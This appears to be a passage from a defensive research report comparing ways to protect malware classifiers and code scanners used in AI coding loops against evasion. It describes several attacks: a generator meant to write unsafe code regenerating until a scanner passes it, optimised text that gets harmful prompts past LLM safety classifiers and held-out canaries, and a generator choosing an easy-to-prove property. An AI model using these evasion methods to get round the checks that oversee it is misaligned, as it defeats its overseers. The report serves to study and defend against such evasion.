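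For malware, the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, present MalSets, an Android classifier that converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all the features. Adding a feature can't reduce these maximums, and the final step that turns them into a score is monotone, so adding features can't lower the score. None of the five families of attack they tested got malware past MalSets, and they report that it matches the best existing classifiers on unaltered apps.

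Harmless features still can't lower the score, so the improvement presumably comes from interpreting the features better. MalSets can interpret text that was not in its training data, which matters because 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year. However, the attacks only added code, and Herzog and colleagues treat removing or obfuscating code as out of scope.

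### ERDALT's extra layer

A monotone classifier resists padding only if padding can't lower its features. EMBER's features include each byte value's share of the file, and an attacker can reduce that share by adding other bytes. A monotone classifier then lowers the score or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) addresses this with a system called ERDALT, which adds a preprocessing layer that combines the original features into new ones before a monotone neural network scores them. If malware swaps one Windows function for an equivalent one, the count for the first falls by one and the count for the second rises by one. The layer can add the two counts together, so the swap leaves the total unchanged.

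More generally, let δ be the effect of one allowed change on the original features. Training adjusts the layer, L, so that L(δ) has no negative entries for any change in the training examples. Because L is linear, a series of changes has the combined effect

L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ)

Every term on the right is zero or positive, so the new features can't fall, and neither can the monotone network's score.

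The guarantee holds only if training covers every possible δ and each change affects every program the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues found that the same added code can have different side effects in different programs, so the second condition will often fail. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and don't claim a certificate for it.

The researchers trained each protected model with 1,033 altered files, then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had detected. Accuracy in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

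| Model, using EMBER features | Accuracy | Files that resisted all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network without the layer | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary neural network with the layer | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (monotone network with the layer) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
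| Random forest on selected features | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, but 4.5 points less accurate than the gradient-boosted trees, the best unprotected model. Without the layer, the monotone network was worse than the ordinary one on both measures, so monotone scoring can do more harm than good when the features are unsuitable.

The last row shows a simpler method that did better than ERDALT on both measures. It discards any feature that one of the example attacks lowered and trains an ordinary model on the rest. A result of 100% here means only that these eight attacks failed when each was given 60 seconds per file.

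### Training on altered malware

In adversarial training, the classifier learns from malware that someone has altered to evade it. The aim is to choose the classifier's settings, φ, to minimise

average over training programs x of [ maximum over x′ in Δ(x) of loss(φ, x′, y) ]

Here Δ(x) contains the allowed alterations of program x, y is its correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the classifier's prediction is. The inner maximum is the loss on the alteration that fools the classifier most, and training makes that loss as small as possible. Nobody can search every alteration, so in practice training uses the worst ones an attack can find. The thoroughness of that attack therefore limits how robust the classifier can be.

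*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless apps to add to Android malware, and when to check the classifier's verdict. The researchers hardened seven classifiers over 15 rounds of training with this attack, and did the same with the code-borrowing attack that Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019. They then ran both attacks with full access to the hardened classifiers.

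| Attack used for training | REPLICANT's success afterwards | 2019 attack's success afterwards | F1 on ordinary apps, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
| 2019 attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

On average, training with REPLICANT protected classifiers against both attacks, while training with the 2019 attack left them open to REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of REPLICANT's examples, since the 2019 attack tends to reuse a small set of code pieces. However, one classifier, HCC, still let the 2019 attack through 51.2% of the time after training with REPLICANT.

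Hardening the classifiers with REPLICANT initially lowered their average F1 score by about 5.6 points, from 80.4%. Over three years of newer apps, however, the hardened classifiers did slightly better on average than the originals, perhaps because the altered malware resembled some of the changes in later real malware. Unit 42's retrained JavaScript classifier improved in a similar way.

The protection largely disappeared when the attacker could use code pieces that the classifiers hadn't been trained with. In one test, the researchers trained the classifiers with half of the available pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, but 91.3% of the time with the full set.

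Routine updates can also weaken the protection. When the researchers updated hardened classifiers every month with newly labelled apps, the success rate of a fixed attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including altered malware in the updates kept the rate at 0.6%.

For generated code, the hard part is defining Δ(x). A language model can rewrite a program in far more ways than a tool that adds pieces of other apps can, so a scanner vendor could only ever train on a small sample of those rewrites. The vendor could still train on flawed programs that passed the scanner but failed independent tests. The result with the full set of code pieces suggests that the vendor would have to keep doing this as coding models change.

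Adversarial training times vary a lot. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows classifiers but left out adversarial training because it was too slow for networks that read raw bytes. The fastest earlier method took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months.

### Certificates for small edits

Certified smoothing proves that no edit below a certain size can change a classifier's verdict. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to raw program bytes. The method randomly deletes most of the file, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

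The proof is easiest to follow for an attacker who overwrites r bytes. Let p be the chance that the method deletes any given byte. With probability pʳ, it deletes all r overwritten bytes, and what remains of the file is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The edit can therefore affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If a share μ of the votes on the original file were for "malicious", the edited file keeps at least

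μ − (1 − pʳ)

The verdict can't change while this bound is above one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers inserted and deleted bytes. They estimate μ from a sample of votes, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

With p at 99.5%, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 138 bytes, because 0.995¹³⁸ is just over one half. The median certified in the main test was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. Smoothing lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. Raising p to 99.9% increased the median to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%.

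A 128-byte certificate has some use, because Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer bytes than that. But four of the six published attacks they tested made edits well beyond the certified size. RS-Del still had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, which is useful evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

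Newer work has enlarged the certificates, though so far only for ordinary text. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the deletion rate with input length. They report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size could come from covering only four or five more edits, because a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about six million possible single-word substitutions.

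In Ponte and colleagues' benchmark, smoothing made the strongest neural network less robust. Its robustness score fell from 0.79 to 0.61 with RS-Del and to between 0.45 and 0.62 with the other smoothing methods, possibly because the attacks inserted large amounts of material from harmless programs, which then made up many of the fragments that the smoothed versions voted on. Smoothing did improve some weaker networks.

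The comparison favored the smoothed classifiers, because they were too slow to attack directly and were tested only on files tuned against other models. Judging by the benchmark's speed score, the strongest network took about three seconds per file with RS-Del and about 0.02 seconds without it.

Some certificates cover changes to the features extracted from a program, not edits to the program itself. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smooth the list of features extracted from a file. In their worked example, the certificate guarantees the verdict for any feature list within a distance of 0.23. If a feature is an unscaled count, adding a single item changes it by 1, which is outside that range.

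Their tests also show little benefit against altered malware. A tool that rewrites programs into equivalent forms barely affected the unprotected classifier, which still caught 99.80%, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. The large differences appeared when the researchers added artificial noise to the features.

For a coding loop, the main problem is the size of its edits. Rewriting one function can change far more than 138 bytes, and a draft written from scratch may have almost nothing in common with the rejected one. A certificate also shows only that a verdict is stable, so if the classifier wrongly passes a program, smoothing can certify that it will wrongly pass close variants too.

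### Stopping instead of trying again

A cap on retries limits how many chances the scorer has to make a mistake. In the first section's example, three tries are enough to get passing code for 99% of requests to the ordinary generator and 35% of requests to the generator that writes only unsafe code. Allowing twenty tries barely increases the ordinary generator's rate but raises the unsafe generator's to 94%. A low cap is therefore a weak defence, but it blocks few ordinary requests.

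The cap also has to apply to the whole task, not just to each run. Someone who submits the same request seven times under a cap of three gets 21 tries, enough for the unsafe generator to succeed 95% of the time. As the PDF experiments showed, a cap doesn't restrict an attacker who can search against a private copy of the classifier. REPLICANT used its own substitute classifier, and its average success rate had reached 43% after about three queries to the real one.

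When a request reaches the cap, the system can refuse it or send it to a person. Based on the earlier calculation, a cap of three rejections seems reasonable. By then, a large share of the remaining requests come from the unsafe generator, and so few remain that reviewing them all is practical. Refusing them would turn away about 1% of ordinary users, possibly the same ones repeatedly if false alarms cluster on certain tasks.

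Stopping at that point has a limited effect on the number of unsafe programs accepted, because most of them pass earlier. Even perfect review of the remaining requests would remove only about 15% of the unsafe programs that the unlimited loop accepts.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the two experts in Lunghi and colleagues' study often disagreed. A reviewer should at least see the rejected drafts along with the final one, because a flaw that was obvious in an early draft may still be in the final one but be harder to spot.

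Withholding the reason for a rejection does little to stop a determined search. A search given only "accept" or "reject" evaded the PDF classifiers. With the same limited feedback, REPLICANT got 78.8% of malware past the Android classifiers within twenty queries in McFadden and colleagues' main experiment.

Withholding the classifier's reasons may do less harm than it seems when the generator is trying to write safe code. When Lunghi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, self-review without a scanner produced nearly as many working, safe programs as Bandit's reports did, but it also left more than twice as many programs that worked but were unsafe. One compromise is to share one scanner's findings with the generator and keep another's entirely secret.

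### A second scorer that the loop never consults

A held-out scorer may not share a gap that the loop has found in the first scorer. In the PDF experiments, this depended heavily on which scorer was held out. Hidost caught nearly all of the files tuned against PDFrate, but PDFrate missed most of those tuned against Hidost.

Leong (2026) studied held-out scorers, called "canaries", in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The classifiers judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful, so the results may not carry over to code. An automated attack added optimised text to 100 prompts, and the target classifier would then accept 49 of them. A canary raised an alarm if its score differed from the target's by more than it did on 95% of clean prompts.

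| Canary | Accepted prompts flagged, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 37 (75.5%) |
| Text-Moderation | 46 (93.9%) |
| Either of these two | 48 (98.0%) |
| Any of three canaries | 48 (98.0%) |

Each canary would also flag about 5% of clean prompts, and using two could raise that to 10%. Leong didn't adjust the thresholds to keep the combined rate at 5%, so the 98.0% is somewhat inflated.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of attack, which uses a classifier's internal workings to choose the added text. The study didn't test genetic algorithms, which resemble the PDF searches, or attacks that spread a request over several queries. It also didn't test TAP, a stronger method in which a language model explores many rewordings of a prompt.

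Leong did test a simpler attack of that last kind, in which a language model reworded each prompt up to 20 times and received the target's score after each attempt. This is essentially a regenerate-until-pass loop, and it succeeded on only 1 of 30 prompts. A separate language-model canary caught that one, but one case is too few to show how well canaries detect rewording. The success rate was far below Unit 42's 88% for JavaScript, perhaps because a reworded harmful request still has to ask for the harmful thing in plain language.

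Canaries did much worse when the attacker could tune the text against both classifiers at once. In a smaller experiment with two closely related models, 11 of 20 prompts ended with scores that would pass both, although some had started that way. Of the 13 that both models originally classified as harmful, the attack succeeded on 6.

A canary's alarm depends on the attack affecting one classifier more than the other. When Leong replaced the optimised text with random text, the Llama Guard canary raised an alarm for only 12.2% of prompts. Blind regeneration doesn't tune code to either classifier, so if both miss a flaw, they will agree and there will be no alarm.

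A held-out scorer stops being held out, and protects less, once its verdicts affect which code the loop keeps. In McFadden and colleagues' results, 43.3% of the malware that REPLICANT prepared against one classifier passed a second classifier when submitted unchanged. When REPLICANT could use the second classifier's verdicts for up to twenty queries, 78.8% passed.

Suppose a held-out scorer rejects 80% of the unsafe code that the first section's unsafe generator gets past the first scorer. If the system checks each finished program once and stops on a rejection, 20% of requests end in unsafe code. If it sends rejections back to the generator and allows unlimited tries, every request ends in unsafe code, and the average number of drafts rises from about 7 to about 37.

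If the held-out scorer rejects the code, the system should therefore end the attempt or call in a person. The same reasoning applies to SPLASH's auditor. A system that uses audit pressure to choose among drafts needs a different check to measure how safe the chosen drafts are.

### Running, testing and proving

Some checks don't depend on how code looks. The most direct is to run the code in a sandbox and watch what it does. Unit 42's two studies suggested that when a rewrite fools a classifier that reads only the code, there is still much the same behaviour to detect.

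Sandboxes have limits too. Gimenez and colleagues note that running programs takes more time and equipment, and that malware can avoid detection by checking whether it is being monitored. If a learned classifier scores the log of the program's behavior, an attacker can also try to disguise the log, as Digregorio and colleagues managed to do with Tarallo. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes monotone scoring for these logs, so that extra harmless-looking activity can't lower the score.

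An ordinary program with a flaw usually behaves well in a sandbox because nobody is attacking it. Finding the flaw requires a security test that tries a specific attack, such as opening another user's file or sending a database command in a form field. Such a test can also distinguish a repair from a disguise, because if an input that crashed the rejected draft still crashes the new one, the rewrite didn't fix the problem. A loop could turn each confirmed finding into a test and run it on every later draft. These tests would serve the same function as the sandbox in the PDF experiments, except that the loop would use them to reject harmful versions instead of keeping them.

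Security tests need functional tests alongside them, because a server that never starts will resist every attack. Security tests also cover only the attacks that the test writers anticipated. A generator that is given the results can learn to pass the tests without fixing the general problem, so it makes sense to keep some tests out of the loop.

A machine-checked proof covers every input within its scope. Someone states a property in a formal language, such as "this function never reads outside its memory". A person or a model then writes a proof that the code has the property, and a small, trusted program checks each step. If this checker works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof, so m in the first section's formula is zero for that property and no number of retries can produce a wrong pass. More tries can only help, because a correct program fails the check until a person or a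 model finds a proof for it.

Until recently, proofs took far too much work to be practical for ordinary code. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first patched bugs it had found in the code.

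A proof rules out wrong passes only for the property it proves. In one of Anthropic's examples, which concerns a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several threads or other kinds of flaw, such as code that shows one customer's records to another.

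This moves the weak point from the code to the property being proved. An empty function is memory-safe, so a loop that checks only memory safety could accept one. If the generator also writes the property, it can pass by choosing one that is easy to prove. Someone else should therefore write or review the property, and the loop should not be able to change it.

### Mistakes and intended harm

Some of these defences suit a generator that makes mistakes, and others suit one told to do harm. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, and no single study compares all these methods.

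| Defence | Generator that makes mistakes | Generator meant to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone classifier | Little use, and may reject repairs | Good against padding, weak against rewriting |
| Adversarial training | Useful if the examples include ordinary rewrites | Useful until the attacker finds new kinds of change |
| Certified smoothing | Little use | Covers only very small edits |
| Cap on retries | Costs few good results | Useful, if the attacker can't start again or search privately |
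| Review after repeated rejections | Rescues some false alarms | Useful, but misses early passes |
| Withholding reasons | Makes repair harder | Slows the search a little |
| Held-out scorer | Useful if its gaps differ from the first scorer's | Useful while the attacker can't query or copy it |
| Security tests | Strong for known kinds of flaw | Covers only the harms that somebody tests for |
| Machine-checked proof | Strong for the stated property | The same, if the attacker can't choose the property |

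The two columns conflict most over feedback. A full explanation and a chance to try again help a generator that makes mistakes, but they also help one meant to do harm. It is rarely clear which kind a coding product is using, but the product can offer explanations and retries at first and withdraw them as rejections accumulate. For example, the first rejection could come with a detailed report, and the third could go to a person.

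Security tests and proofs avoid most of this conflict because they don't depend on why the code is unsafe. A test that tries to read another user's file gives the same result whether the missing permission check was an oversight or deliberate.
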